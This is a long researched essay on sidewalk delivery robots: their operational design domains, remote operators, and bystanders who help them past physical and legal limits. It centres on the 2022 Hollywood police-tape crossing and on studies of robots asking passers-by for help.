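# How bystanders help robots past the limits their designers set

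## How a robot's limits are set and how a bystander can change them

A sidewalk delivery robot is a small wheeled vehicle that carries food, groceries or parcels along footways, mostly without anyone steering it. American law often calls it a personal delivery device. Serve Robotics, a Californian company that delivers for Uber Eats and DoorDash, had more than 2,000 of them at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Starship runs robots in Britain, the US, Estonia, Germany and Finland. It says on its *Who we are* page that they have made over 7 million deliveries and cross roads about 150,000 times a day.

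These robots stop often, and it takes the people around them only a few seconds to change whatever made them stop. A bystander is someone who happens to be near a robot and neither uses it nor works for the company that runs it. On the street, staff can be hard to tell from bystanders. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, followed delivery robots through two districts of Seoul and found field operators trailing them in casual clothes and face masks to blend into the crowd.

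### How the robot gets along a street

*Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2023) describes the Starship robot as knee-high, with six wheels and a weight of about 35 kg. It moves at about 4 miles per hour, roughly walking pace, while Serve's newest model can reach 11.

ASME's *Using Robots to Deliver the Goods* explains that the company maps the neighbourhood before service begins, including features such as the curb cuts where a wheeled robot can leave the footway. The map determines which routes the robots can use, and they cross roads only at points the company has marked beforehand, according to Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022). A digital fence keeps them inside the mapped area.

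A map made in advance cannot show what people have since put on the street, so the robot also needs live sensing. Starship's robots carry twelve cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar; Serve's add LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser. Starship says its robots slow when an object is beside them, stop completely when one is in front of them, and do not cross a road if there is doubt about it. Serve's robots also have a mechanical brake that stops them if power or computing fails.

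This caution delays robots. On the English streets where Pelikan and colleagues filmed, scaffolding held up one robot for a minute, and wheelie bins on collection day caused repeated stops of 30 seconds to over a minute. In *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA*, Lichtenberg (2025) reported a Serve co-founder's account of exotic pets confusing robots.

When the software cannot carry on, a remote operator, a company employee who watches the robot through its cameras, can take over. At Serve, remote supervisors monitor the fleet over mobile video. They step in at intersections, or when a robot cannot get through on its own, and guide it with a gaming controller while watching several camera feeds, according to Caplin News' *'It's kind of adorable'*. The robot's automatic braking should override any command that would cause a collision. If the trouble is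 physical, such as damage or an empty battery, the company sends someone who works nearby.

SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary most of the industry uses, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). In remote assistance the operator gives information or advice while the machine keeps driving itself, whereas in remote driving the operator steers and brakes in real time. Companies are not always clear about how closely their staff watch the robots. Starship states on its general page that a remote assistant monitors them constantly, but describes assistants as "on standby" in *7 million deliveries and counting*.

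Companies have an economic reason to keep supervisors on standby instead of having them watch each robot constantly. Serve describes its robots as having Level 4 autonomy, meaning that they can drive for periods without human oversight within their intended conditions, and it values this because one supervisor can then look after several deliveries at once. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) note in *Attune*, their work on where operators look, that some operators of robot fleets watch their feeds continuously and others respond to alerts. In either arrangement, a passer-by may act on a robot while its operator is looking at a different one.

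An attentive operator can also make a bad decision. A robot from another company, Coco Robotics, crashed at a bus shelter. A Coco vice president attributed the crash to muted light on the glass and a remote operator's decision to steer through the shelter, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*.

### What the designers specify and where the robot goes

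Engineers call the places, conditions and situations in which a system is designed to operate its operational design domain. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, makes the idea exact by starting from the surroundings. Take every attribute that matters (type of road, presence of pedestrians, speed) and let D₁, D₂ and so on be the sets of values that each can take. The operational domain is then every possible combination:

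OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A specification is a finite list of statements about those attributes. In Shakeri's example, the system may run only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. The operational design domain is the part of OD where all the statements are true.

The operating envelope is the set of situations in which the system actually operates, whether or not its designers specified them. Suppose a café uses a robot to deliver soup to a flat 600 metres away, and the designers have specified only mapped, paved footways and one crossing with traffic lights. On Monday the robot makes the trip and encounters only what they specified. On Tuesday builders have closed the footway with a plastic barrier while they dig. The robot stops, a passer-by slides the barrier aside, the sensors register free space, and the robot drives through the worksite. The operating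 envelope now includes a worksite, although the operational design domain is unchanged because nobody has edited the specification.

A robot can also fail at a task inside its domain. Suppose that on Wednesday the crossing light will turn green only if someone presses the button. The crossing is well inside the domain, but nobody comes past to press the button, so the robot stays at the kerb and the soup isn't delivered.

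The way the designers wrote their list determines whether it covers conditions they never considered. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes a restrictive definition, which includes only what it names, from a permissive one, which includes everything it does not expressly exclude. If no one at the company thought about worksites, a restrictive list excludes them and a permissive list includes them. Tuesday's trip therefore departs from the design only if the list is restrictive.

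The barrier blocked the robot's way, and it may also have been the only sign that the footway was closed. If so, once the passer-by moves it, a robot that relies on its sensors can no longer detect the closure.

Brettin and colleagues describe a similar case on the road. An automated car reaches a construction site outside its domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it through and hands control back at the far end. They worry that the connection could fail halfway. The operator could then no longer steer, and the car may be unable to bring itself to a low-risk stop because nobody designed it for those conditions. They call the result an undefined state. A bystander who waves a robot into a worksite and walks on leaves it in much the same position, except that an operator may never have known about it. At 4 miles per hour the likely harm is far smaller than on a motorway, and stopping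 is usually a reasonable response, though less so beside a trench or in the path of a digger.

A bystander's help bears on the robot's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) treats the argument and the materials it cites, such as test results, as together making up the case. Evidence gathered on open footways supports a claim about open footways. Whether it also supports a claim about a robot that a passer-by has helped past its limits depends on whether the people who wrote the case considered such passers-by.

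### What kind of limit stopped it

Some limits are physical. Delivery robots cannot open doors or push lift buttons (Axios, *Robots learn to ask humans for help*, 2026), and they struggle on bad pavement. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (*Sharing the Sidewalk*, 2023) observed a six-month trial of small robots from the startup Kiwibot in Pittsburgh, where cracked or missing sidewalks and other obstructions made much of one neighbourhood too hard to navigate.

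Companies set other limits through software or staff instructions. Starship's robot could roll across the road at an unmapped point, but the company does not let it. The Pittsburgh robots never went out in heavy rain or snow. A Serve spokesperson told Vice that the company's standard procedure is to reroute rather than cross barrier tape.

Some limits apply to everyone because law or custom sets them, such as a police line, a closed footway, or the cones a restaurant worker puts round an open cellar hatch. A strip of tape works because people know what it means, though it would hardly hold back a 35 kg machine.

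A boundary is a limit the robot ought to respect, such as one set by a company rule or a public prohibition, unlike a crack in the pavement. Many things are both a boundary and a physical limit. A locked front door stops a robot that has no hand to open it, and residents lock it to keep strangers out. A bystander who holds the door open removes both limits, but may have been thinking only of the robot's inability to open it.

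Limits also differ in who may lift them. Anyone with a free arm can help a robot past a physical limit, but only the company can relax its own rules, and only a police officer, a site manager or a resident can properly waive a closure or a lock. Bystanders can nearly always give physical help but seldom have the authority to lift the other limits, and a robot at the kerb has few ways to check whether they do.

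### What kind of help the bystander gives

Recovery help lets a stuck robot resume what its designers already allow it to do. In Pittsburgh, a woman found a robot with its front wheel caught at the edge of the sidewalk. She studied it for about a minute, spoke to it softly, lifted it out, patted it and left. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews a study by Dobrosovestnova and colleagues in which passers-by in Tallinn freed robots stuck in snow.

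A substitute action is a step that a bystander performs because the robot cannot. For example, Pelikan and colleagues filmed a person who interrupted a walk to press a pedestrian crossing button for a waiting robot.

An everyday example of boundary-crossing help is a neighbour who holds open the lobby door of a locked apartment building for a robot that no one inside has let in. This is also a substitute action, since the robot could not have opened the door itself, but it raises a question of safety because the robot crosses a boundary.

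A bystander can use the same gesture to clear an obstacle or to let a robot past a limit. One day in Pittsburgh, a vacuum tube ran across the sidewalk from a shop to a van. A robot came within a foot of it, turned around, rolled away, then came back and did it again. Later, a construction worker saw a robot approaching the tube and lifted it so the robot could roll underneath. The tube was in the way by accident and nobody had closed the sidewalk, so his help didn't change where the robot was supposed to go. If he had lifted a builder's tape to the same height, the robot would have registered the same clear path and driven into a closed site. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to know why the object was there and whether the person moving it had any right to do so.

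Sometimes the person decides whether to let a robot through. The restaurant worker with the cones, whom Pelikan and colleagues filmed, saw a robot coming, pulled his trolley in and waited until it had passed before placing a cone. Although he was a bystander to the robot, the decision was his because it was his workspace.

Most of what people do for robots is smaller than any of this. They make minor adjustments, called accommodation, to let a robot get through. For example, two friends drop into single file, or a man turns sideways against a lamppost and holds up his bag. Accommodation doesn't change the robot's limits, but without it the robot might not get far down a busy street.

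### Obstructing and redirecting

Because a robot must halt for a toddler, anyone can halt it at will. Children in Pittsburgh stood in front of the robots to see what would happen, and the robots stopped. The trial recorded 17 incidents involving outsiders. Seven were kicks, and in three people flipped a robot or threw it into a dumpster. Obstruction shrinks a robot's operating envelope because it keeps the robot from going where its designers intended.

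Redirecting a robot is similar to helping it cross a boundary. Weinberg and colleagues report that people repeatedly picked robots up and set them down off their routes. The same lift that frees a stuck wheel can put a robot somewhere that is off-limits on its map. A bystander's intention does not always distinguish redirecting from helping. Two boys found a robot backed against a wall, and one said he thought it was stuck. They pushed and pulled it about two feet, then ran to a second robot and blocked its way.

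### Four views of the help

When a bystander's help goes wrong, companies say their operator made the decision. On this view, a bystander who lifts a barrier only changes the robot's surroundings, and the company's own staff choose whether to drive on. Serve explained a robot's passage under police tape in Hollywood this way, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Others think robots should ask for help. Serve's prototype Maggie asks pedestrians aloud to press the crossing button, and the robot in the campus field study *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) displayed a message on a screen that it was stuck because it was uncertain. Some passers-by helped, out of sympathy or because they thought it would improve the algorithm, but indifference was more common than the researchers had expected.

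Security researchers are warier and see the same kindness as overtrust, which means trusting a robot more than the evidence about its purpose or risk warrants. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Piggybacking Robots* with a robot that asked passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. If people open doors for a robot whose purpose they cannot check, anyone with a robot can take advantage of their kindness.

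On the last view, help is a burden that the service already places on people who never agreed to bear it. Cheon and Shin argue that supposedly autonomous delivery depends on shop staff, hidden operators and pedestrians who give way, and Pelikan and colleagues describe people on the street as granting the robots passage.

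## The view that the company's operator decides: the Hollywood police tape incident

At about 9:45 a.m. on 13 September 2022, according to KOAA's *Food delivery robot rolls through Los Angeles crime scene*, a caller reported gunshots at Hollywood High School in Los Angeles. Police taped off the area around the school. The call was a hoax, but officers were still treating it as a possible shooting at about ten o'clock, when a Serve robot named Connie came along the sidewalk towards the tape. William Gude, who runs the police watchdog account Film the Police LA, filmed the robot going through. His video had more than 650,000 views within days.

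### What happened at the tape

Serve's rules at the time required a remote operator to monitor and assist the robot at every intersection. An operator also took control if an obstacle, such as a construction zone or a fallen tree, held the robot up for 30 seconds. TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022) gives the company's account, drawing on an interview with Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani. The robot had just finished a delivery and was approaching the intersection when an operator took over, as the rules required, and paused at the tape. Bystanders then raised the tape and apparently waved the robot on, and the operator drove it through.

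Sportskeeda reported that the robot in the video stopped twice, first at the crosswalk a few metres short of the tape and then inches away from it. The robot's antennae touched the tape before anyone lifted the tape, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *See A Food Delivery Robot Barrel Through A Police Crime Scene*. American Police Beat's *Food delivery robot drives through LAPD active crime scene in viral video* (2022) reports that a TV cameraman lifted it. Vice noted that a passer-by asks on the soundtrack what would happen if there were a bomb inside, and another answers that a robot would be the easiest way to deliver one.

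The robot crossed the street and paused at the far side, then made its way through the officers and civilians standing there, according to Government Technology's *Where did a food delivery robot crash a crime scene?*. Officers stepped off the sidewalk to let it by, and one of them then secured the tape around a traffic light post. Officers were stricter with other people, directing a crowd across the street, including parents with children at the school, while the robot rolled past.

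Gude remembered the robot's approach as pushier than the company described it. He told Gizmodo (*Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*) that the robot kept aggressively trying to get around the tape until the cameraman lifted it.

It is also unclear who waved the robot through. Serve said the supervisor "believed they were being waved through" but did not say by whom. TechCrunch's report attributes the gesture to bystanders, while WTAM's *Food Delivery Robot Rolls Right Through An Active Crime Scene* (2022) says the supervisor thought officers had made it. Sportskeeda describes the man at the tape encouraging the robot through. FOX6's *Delivery robot goes through crime scene* mentions only that he lifted the tape, which may have been the only gesture anyone made.

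If the operator took the cameraman for a police officer, the mistake was about who was there, but if the operator knew he was a bystander and went ahead anyway, it was about who may open a police line.

### The case for blaming the operator

Kashani thought that the robot was right to stop, that it would never have crossed by itself, and that the error was a person's decision to keep going. There are good reasons to agree. Serve's rule against crossing barrier tape already covered the situation. An operator who followed it would have turned the robot away whether the tape was up or down, and the cameraman's gesture would have made no difference.

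The operator was also the person best placed to prevent the crossing. Serve employed the operator, had given them the controls, and could train them, but it cannot train every bystander. If the company could attribute the decision to whoever lifted the tape, nobody accountable for the robot would have made it.

Kashani had already argued before the Hollywood incident that operators are unreliable, so this was not an excuse he invented afterwards. In an early 2022 interview, preserved in Alliance of CEOs' *Serve Robotics' new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don't require human assist*, he said that a company relying on remote operation for safety needs perfectly reliable mobile networks and operators who never make mistakes, and that neither can be achieved consistently. After the incident he made the point more strongly, telling TechCrunch that people make a lot of mistakes and that "we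 need to rely more on AI." The local technology newsletter dot.LA accepted his account and said the robot was not at fault.

### Why the crossing took two people

The early interview also counts against Serve. The company knew that operators would sometimes make mistakes, but it still left them to decide at intersections and blockades, the two places where Kashani said its robots did not typically operate on their own. In Hollywood, the robot met both at once. Leaving these decisions to operators may well have been the best arrangement available in 2022, but an operator's mistake at a barrier was a foreseeable failure of the system Serve had built, even if it was also human error.

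Accounts differ on who stopped the robot. TechCrunch reports that the operator took over before the robot reached the tape and then paused there, but Kashani credits the robot with stopping. Both could be true, because Sportskeeda describes two stops. The software may have stopped the robot at the crosswalk, where an operator had to take over anyway, and the operator may have stopped it at the tape. If so, the robot stopped for an intersection, which is no evidence that its software recognised a police line. The attempts to get round the tape that Gude saw would then have been the operator's, and perhaps the start of the rerouting that the rule required. Serve should be able to tell who stopped the robot from the trip data it pulled.

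Kashani's claim that the robot would never have crossed alone is plausible for a tape stretched across its path, but it is less clear what the software would have done once the tape was lifted. In Jersey City, a robot from another company, Avride, entered a working fire scene that firefighters had taped off at chest height. Battalion chief Richard Gorman reports in 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity* that, according to Avride's logistics manager, the robot would have recognised a traffic cone, which stands within its view, and kept out. The firefighters eventually moved a ladder and a hose so that it could leave. Serve's sensors are different, so the case proves nothing about them, but a man who lifts a tape to let a robot underneath raises it to about the height at which the Avride robot did not respond to it.

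By Serve's own account, the rule that a human had to give the go-ahead protected the police line, so it matters what led the operator to give it. The operator had paused while the tape was down and moved on only after the cameraman raised it. The robot needed both people to get through. It would probably have gone another way if the cameraman hadn't raised the tape, and if Kashani is right, it would have stayed at the corner without the operator.

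The cameraman changed the robot's surroundings, as the company's view holds, but he also gave the operator a reason to think the robot was allowed to cross. The people who lift police tape are usually police, so an operator watching through a camera could easily take the lift as permission. The cameraman may have assumed that a company's robot would not go anywhere it shouldn't. If so, each was relying on the other to know whether the robot was allowed through.

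The officers on the far side could have stopped the robot, but they made way for it. It was already inside the tape by then, so they may have assumed someone had let it in.

### What an operator can see and ask

Kashani said the answer was to give people "enough context to make good decisions", but the operator in Hollywood may have had very little. In areas where Serve's robots drove themselves, including Hollywood, the video feed was off except when a robot requested help or crossed an intersection. The operator may therefore have started watching at the corner, without having seen the street leading up to it, where a pedestrian would have noticed the crowd and the police and worked out that something was wrong.

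The camera's position makes this worse. Gorman points out that a delivery robot's sensors are fixed at the robot's height, so its field of view is low. The operator can see a raised tape and a beckoning arm clearly while the person's face, badge or press pass is out of the frame. He also found that remote operators are slow to reach a good decision because they first have to work out how the robot got into trouble.

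Even large objects can be hard to make out. A Serve robot hit a bus shelter in Chicago on 22 March 2026, two days before the Coco crash. In a report carried by GRASP Lab, Kashani said that three of the robot's sensors had failed at once and that its video showed the glass was difficult to see.

A better connection solves only part of this. Serve chose a video link from the Israeli company DriveU.auto, which claims very low delay and high reliability, according to The Robot Report. But in Hollywood, as far as anyone has said, the operator was watching the right robot over a working link and still misjudged the gesture. The 2026 research on operators' attention and on dropped connections deals with different failures.

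An unsure pedestrian would have asked one of the officers across the street, which would have settled the matter. Asking the cameraman would have been less useful, since he had no more authority to permit the crossing than to lift the tape. Some machines let an operator talk to officers. The robotaxi company Zoox, for example, fits two-way audio to the outside of its vehicles' doors so that emergency responders can speak with a remote operator (*Law Enforcement Interaction Plan*, 2025). News accounts of the Hollywood crossing describe no conversation between an operator and the officers.

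### What Serve proposed and what it has done since

Kashani told TechCrunch that Serve would train operators to follow the existing procedure and write new rules for what to do when someone tries to wave a robot through a barricade. He also suggested that police could send the robots current information about incidents so the robots could avoid them. Another idea was software that would recognise law enforcement, alert the operator and remind them of local law.

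The operator rule is the easiest of these to adopt, and it might have been enough in Hollywood, but only if it covered police as well as bystanders. If the operator believed the people waving were officers, they would not have thought a rule against obeying strangers applied. Serve promised at the time to make sure that staff followed its procedures, in a statement reproduced in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Serve Robotics all apologies as delivery robot rolls through crime scene*. Nearly four years later, the company's head of safety described its methods at length in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026). They include trained supervisors and a root-cause analysis before a robot involved in an incident returns to service. Streeter does not mention gestures from bystanders, though Serve may well have a rule about them in an internal manual.

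Keeping a robot still also causes problems when it is already in the wrong place. On 15 June 2026 a DoorDash robot rolled into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, without needing a passer-by to wave it on. *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (Prada, 2026) reports that officers repeatedly ordered it to turn round, but it stayed even when they set off a flash-bang. KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) says the team was using the explosives on the window of a home. A company technician eventually removed the robot. DoorDash said that it had behaved as designed by stopping and waiting.

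On police data, Serve has built something more modest than Kashani described. Diaz explains in *Introducing Our First Responder Interaction Plan (FRIP)* that the plan offers police and fire services briefings, reference materials and an operations centre they can contact at any hour to have robots paused, rerouted or disabled. This could have helped in Hollywood, but only if an officer responding to a reported school shooting had thought to contact Serve, which a live feed would have made unnecessary.

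Serve sought a "dialogue" with the Los Angeles police in August 2022, before the incident, according to emails in 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*. The exchanges that the outlet describes are about theft, vandalism and video evidence, not about sending robots around live incidents. Replying to the records request published as *Serve delivery robot reports* (2023), the department told Jason Koebler that it could find no presentations about Serve from August 2022 onward.

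Streeter says that Serve's maps, where it has them, can include construction zones and enclosed spaces, but he describes neither a police feed nor software that recognises officers. An incident in April 2026, also filmed by Gude's account, suggests that any rerouting was at best incomplete. In *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident*, Landymore reports that two robots that appeared to be Serve's approached a group of police, firefighters and paramedics who were attending to a man in Hollywood. One backed away after half a minute, while the other stood less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, until the man left on a stretcher. A data feed might not have caught an emergency that small and sudden.

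### How the people dropped out of the story

Gude's original post, which Futurism reproduced, said the robot was forcing its way across a crime scene. Vice's report began by saying the robot had "decided" that police tape would not stop it, but later quoted Serve about the supervisor and described the person raising the tape. CTV News' *Food delivery robot barges through crime scene in Los Angeles* described the robot, Connie, as determined to get a meal to her customers and slipping past the tape, although Serve said the robot had already delivered the meal.

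Later accounts are shorter and leave out the operator and the cameraman. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*, published after the Chicago crash, mentions a Serve robot that drove under police tape in 2022. The summary line in the AI Incident Database's *Delivery Robot Rolled Through Crime Scene* also mentions only the robot, although the full headline of the TechCrunch report filed under it ends with "because humans told it to".

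The incident reached the academic literature in the same form. Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, introduce their study of TikTok videos with a robot "ignoring police tape and barging through a crime scene". They take it as a sign that researchers need to study how robots and people interact in real settings. The full story would have been more useful to them, because they recommend that robots show people when they need assistance, and here a person helped a robot through a police line without being asked.

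Better sensors would not have told the operator whether the cameraman had any right to lift the tape, but a reader who knows only the short version would conclude that the robot failed to detect the tape and that Serve needed better sensors. Leaving out the cameraman's help also makes it hard to count cases where bystanders help robots cross boundaries, because anyone searching incident summaries for them would miss this one.

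## The view that help is a resource robots should ask for

Every remedy Kashani proposed after Hollywood would have given bystanders less say over where a robot goes. Some robot designers instead think robots should ask the people around them for help, because no robot will cope with everything it meets on a street and a passer-by is usually nearer than a technician. Molenaar (2026), in *Designing help-seeking strategies and affordances for non-humanoid robots in public spaces*, argues that asking someone nearby could make it much simpler to recover a stuck or lost robot, and that robots don't yet commonly do it. The designers also report that many people enjoy helping.

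Serve has since adopted part of the idea. In a promotional video, its prototype Maggie thanks a pedestrian for pressing the crossing button, and the two cross the road together. Kashani told Axios in April 2026 that the company had solved "the final pieces of the puzzle" for bringing robots into society. Maggie was then the only Serve robot that could hold a conversation. Doing so takes so much battery power and computing that T-Mobile's network does some of the processing.

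### From office lifts to the street

The idea is older than today's delivery fleets. Around 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built CoBot, a wheeled robot that escorted visitors round an office building and later carried messages and objects between offices. It had no arms, so it asked people to press lift buttons and open doors for it. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots* page calls this "symbiotic autonomy", meaning that the robot keeps track of its own limitations and asks for help with them.

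Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, worked out when it should ask. For each action the software estimates p, the probability that the robot can complete it alone, and the robot asks for help if

p < threshold

For opening a door p is always 0, so CoBot always asks. For driving down a corridor p depends on how well the robot knows where it is. The software keeps many guesses about its position and looks at the best cluster of them. If D is the spread of that cluster and t is the largest spread the designers will accept, then

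p₁ = 1 − D/(2t) when D ≤ t, and p₁ = 0 when D > t

With a threshold of 0.5, the robot asks where it is if and only if the spread exceeds t. A second measure, p₂, is the largest share of the guesses that agree on the next move. Its threshold is 1, so any disagreement can prompt a question.

*Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) describes how CoBot asked people for help taking the lift. It waited at the lift until someone came, asked them to press the button and hold the doors, drove in, and asked them to press the floor number and hold the doors again on arrival. If nobody came, it went to fetch someone from an office. It chose the office by weighing the distance, the chance of interrupting a meeting and how often the person there had helped lately. Most of the 50 people the researchers had surveyed said they would walk up to 15 metres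 to help. Their willingness depended on how often and how recently the robot had asked them.

Veloso, Biswas and colleagues report in *CoBots* that four CoBots had driven more than 1,000 km in the university's buildings by 2015. More recently, Arlt, Reister and colleagues describe in *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators* a robot that can operate some lifts by itself and, like the CoBots, asks for help when it can't.

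A robot can ask for help more easily in an office than on a street. Rosenthal and Veloso's helpers worked in the building that the robot served, and the 2010 definition of a symbiotic relationship requires the robot to do tasks for people and people to help it in return. A pedestrian who frees a robot delivering a stranger's dinner gets nothing back, which is why some critics regard such requests as exploitation.

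### What makes people willing

Xinyan Yu, a design researcher at the University of Sydney, has done much of the research on robots asking bystanders for help. She and her colleagues took the situations they studied from 177 TikTok videos of delivery robots. Typically, a robot needed people to move out of its way, press a crossing button or push it free.

Yu, Hoggenmueller and Tomitsch (2024), in *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration*, had 17 researchers, designers and postgraduate students in fields connected with urban robots act these situations out. One sat behind one-way film in a cardboard box on wheels, with a pole as the delivery robot's flag, and had secret instructions to get help without speaking. The "pedestrian" knew only that they were on their way to, say, the supermarket.

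The pedestrians helped in seven of the nine sessions, although four of them said they might behave differently on a real street. Simple movements made the request clear. One player turned the box towards the crossing button, backed away and repeated this until the pedestrian understood. Eight participants said empathy moved them to help. Among the reasons not to help, ten participants felt no responsibility for the robot, seven thought they lacked the expertise, and one wondered whether it would explode.

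When polite signals failed, some of the people playing robots chased pedestrians or blocked their way, and one rubbed his box against a man's chest. The player later admitted that he had thought of pushing the man into the road. Although he was a person in a box and not a delivery robot, he had been given only one aim, to get help. A designer who judges requests only by how much help they get could end up with a similarly pushy machine.

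The team then compared three ways for a robot to ask for help in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024). Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 24 participants met a simulated Starship robot in each of the three situations. In one version, the robot explained its problem aloud and told participants what to do (it was stuck, so please push it out). In another, it showed an animated sad face. In the third, it projected a game onto the ground. Participants freed the stuck robot by pushing it after Pac-Man ghosts that appeared in the direction it needed to go, and at the crossing, pressing the button fired shots at projected enemies.

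Participants refused in only seven of the 216 encounters, so the differences lie in how they rated the requests. They found speech by far the clearest and the least polite. Two exclaimed "How rude!", and seven said they felt obliged to help. They were most willing to help in response to the games, and significantly more willing than in response to speech. When the researchers looked at the situations separately, this difference was significant only for the stuck robot, which took the most effort to help. The sad face won sympathy but made the robot seem less competent, and three participants felt it was manipulating them.

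The claim that people enjoy helping gets mixed support here. Half the participants reported a sense of accomplishment after the games, but on average participants were in a better mood before the experiment than after helping, whichever way the robot asked. Yu and colleagues suspect that the novelty of the headset inflated the first mood rating. One participant pointed out that novelty may also have made the games more appealing, and four said they might stop helping a talking robot if they kept meeting it.

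### Asking real passers-by

People who have volunteered for an experiment have little reason to walk past a robot that needs help, so the study in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* took place on a university campus. The robot stopped at a puddle with leaves in it, whose reflections could plausibly confuse a camera, and a pair of lenses like binoculars flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look saw the puddle from the robot's position, with the doubtful area coloured in, and a written request for help. The designers hid the message this way hoping to attract people through curiosity without putting pressure on anyone else. In this Wizard of Oz study, one researcher drove the robot while another listened to what people said and changed the text on the screen.

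The robot got help from 29 individuals or groups in 15.5 hours at three locations. The researchers estimated that roughly 13,000 people walked past in that time. During the study they added a waving flagpole and then a beep. Neither significantly increased help, though the beep did make more people look. Of 21 people who noticed the robot and left, nine hadn't realised that it needed anything.

Those who helped mostly seem to have liked it. Groups laughed and cheered the robot on, and 13 of the 24 people interviewed after engaging with it described the experience as positive. Ten said they trusted the robot more as a result. However, the interviewees were people who had chosen to stop. The four who hoped to improve the robot's algorithm were mistaken, because a researcher with a gamepad was making the decisions.

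Asking aloud can produce more help in less time. In *I Can't Help Myself!*, Liang, Ricci and colleagues (2025) drove a robot with a screen up to people in two university buildings and asked for directions to places such as lifts and water fountains. In about five hours, 111 people gave directions and agreed to take part in the study. However, giving directions is easier than crouching at a peephole, and the researchers left out everyone who refused, so the share of people who helped is unknown. In an older experiment cited in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, a robot asked for directions about 100 times and got them 36 times.

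The newest figure comes from Molenaar's thesis, finished in September 2026. When a robot signalled in a public place that it was stuck, 12% of random bystanders were willing and able to help. That is low for any one person but quite good for the robot. If each passer-by has a 12% chance of helping, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person in ten will do so is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%

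On a busy pavement ten people may pass within a minute or two, which is probably sooner than a technician could get there.

### The same request at a boundary

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the robot ought to move on. That was true in all of Yu's experiments. The simulated robot was trying to use an ordinary crossing, and the researchers had made sure that the puddle was safe to drive through. The other requests were just as innocent. In *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans*, a small humanoid asked passers-by to open a public door. Yu's robots also didn't tell people when not to help. Booth and colleagues had a robot ask for help at the door of a locked dormitory, which people should have refused, but they did this to test for overtrust rather than to design a better request.

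The help-seeking studies give little evidence about whether people can tell good help from bad. Anyone who told the campus robot to keep going was right. Liang and colleagues were interested in how people phrased directions, so they didn't check whether the directions were correct. In virtual reality, people refused because pushing was too much effort or because they hadn't understood the request, and nobody refused because they thought the robot should stay where it was.

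The planning rules for CoBot show how easily a designer can overlook whether a helper has the right to help. The robot may ask for help when an action has failed and a person is next to it. Since it has no hands, its probability of opening a closed door by itself is 0, even if somebody has locked that door to keep it out. Rosenthal and Veloso later added an estimate of whether the helper knows how to do the task, but not of whether the helper has the right to do it. This may not matter much in an office where everyone knows the robot and its errands, but it matters more on a street, where a robot can meet a police line and a passer-by who has never seen it before.

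Suppose only 3% of people would help a robot past police tape, compared with the 12% who would help it out of a pothole. Among ten passers-by, the chance that at least one will help is about 26% at the tape and 72% at the pothole. If a better request doubles everyone's willingness, those chances rise to 46% and 94%. Boundary-crossing help nearly doubles, while recovery help has little room to grow because it was already likely. The 3% is invented, and the calculation ignores the influence that real passers-by have on one another. Still, a robot that keeps asking needs only one person to say yes, so the least careful person in the crowd can decide whether it crosses, however careful people are on average.

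A good request may also weaken the hesitation that would keep people from helping a robot past a boundary it should not cross. Five of the people who left the campus robot alone did so because it belonged to somebody else. Others looked around for whoever was in charge of it. The researchers treat this hesitation as a barrier to overcome and suggest that the robot signal that people are free to step in. That makes sense at a puddle, where the hesitation left a robot stranded for no reason. At a police line the hesitation is useful, because someone who looks for the person in charge will probably find a police officer.

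Each of the three styles of request could make that second look less likely. A participant in the virtual-reality study said that a spoken instruction almost made you feel you had to help. Another liked the game because it was "distracting me from the process of helping". Such distraction is welcome when someone is pushing a heavy robot out of a hole, but less so when they also need to notice where the robot will go next. Yu and colleagues worry that a game could also distract people from traffic.

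Bystanders also influence one another. On campus, some approached the robot only after seeing others do so. *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in a realistic simulation and interprets the results as showing that people can learn a norm of helping robots by watching others. Such a norm would suit delivery companies, but it could also lead people to lift a barrier for a robot because they saw someone else do it, without wondering why the barrier is there.

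*Peek into the 'White-Box'* cites the Hollywood crossing to show what can happen when a robot has no human collaborator to turn to, although two people helped that robot through. The researchers acknowledge that bystanders may give unreliable help, and call for oversight so that this help doesn't "compromise the robot's functionality". But the Hollywood robot was functioning well enough, and the police line needed protecting instead.

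### A robot that explains why it stopped

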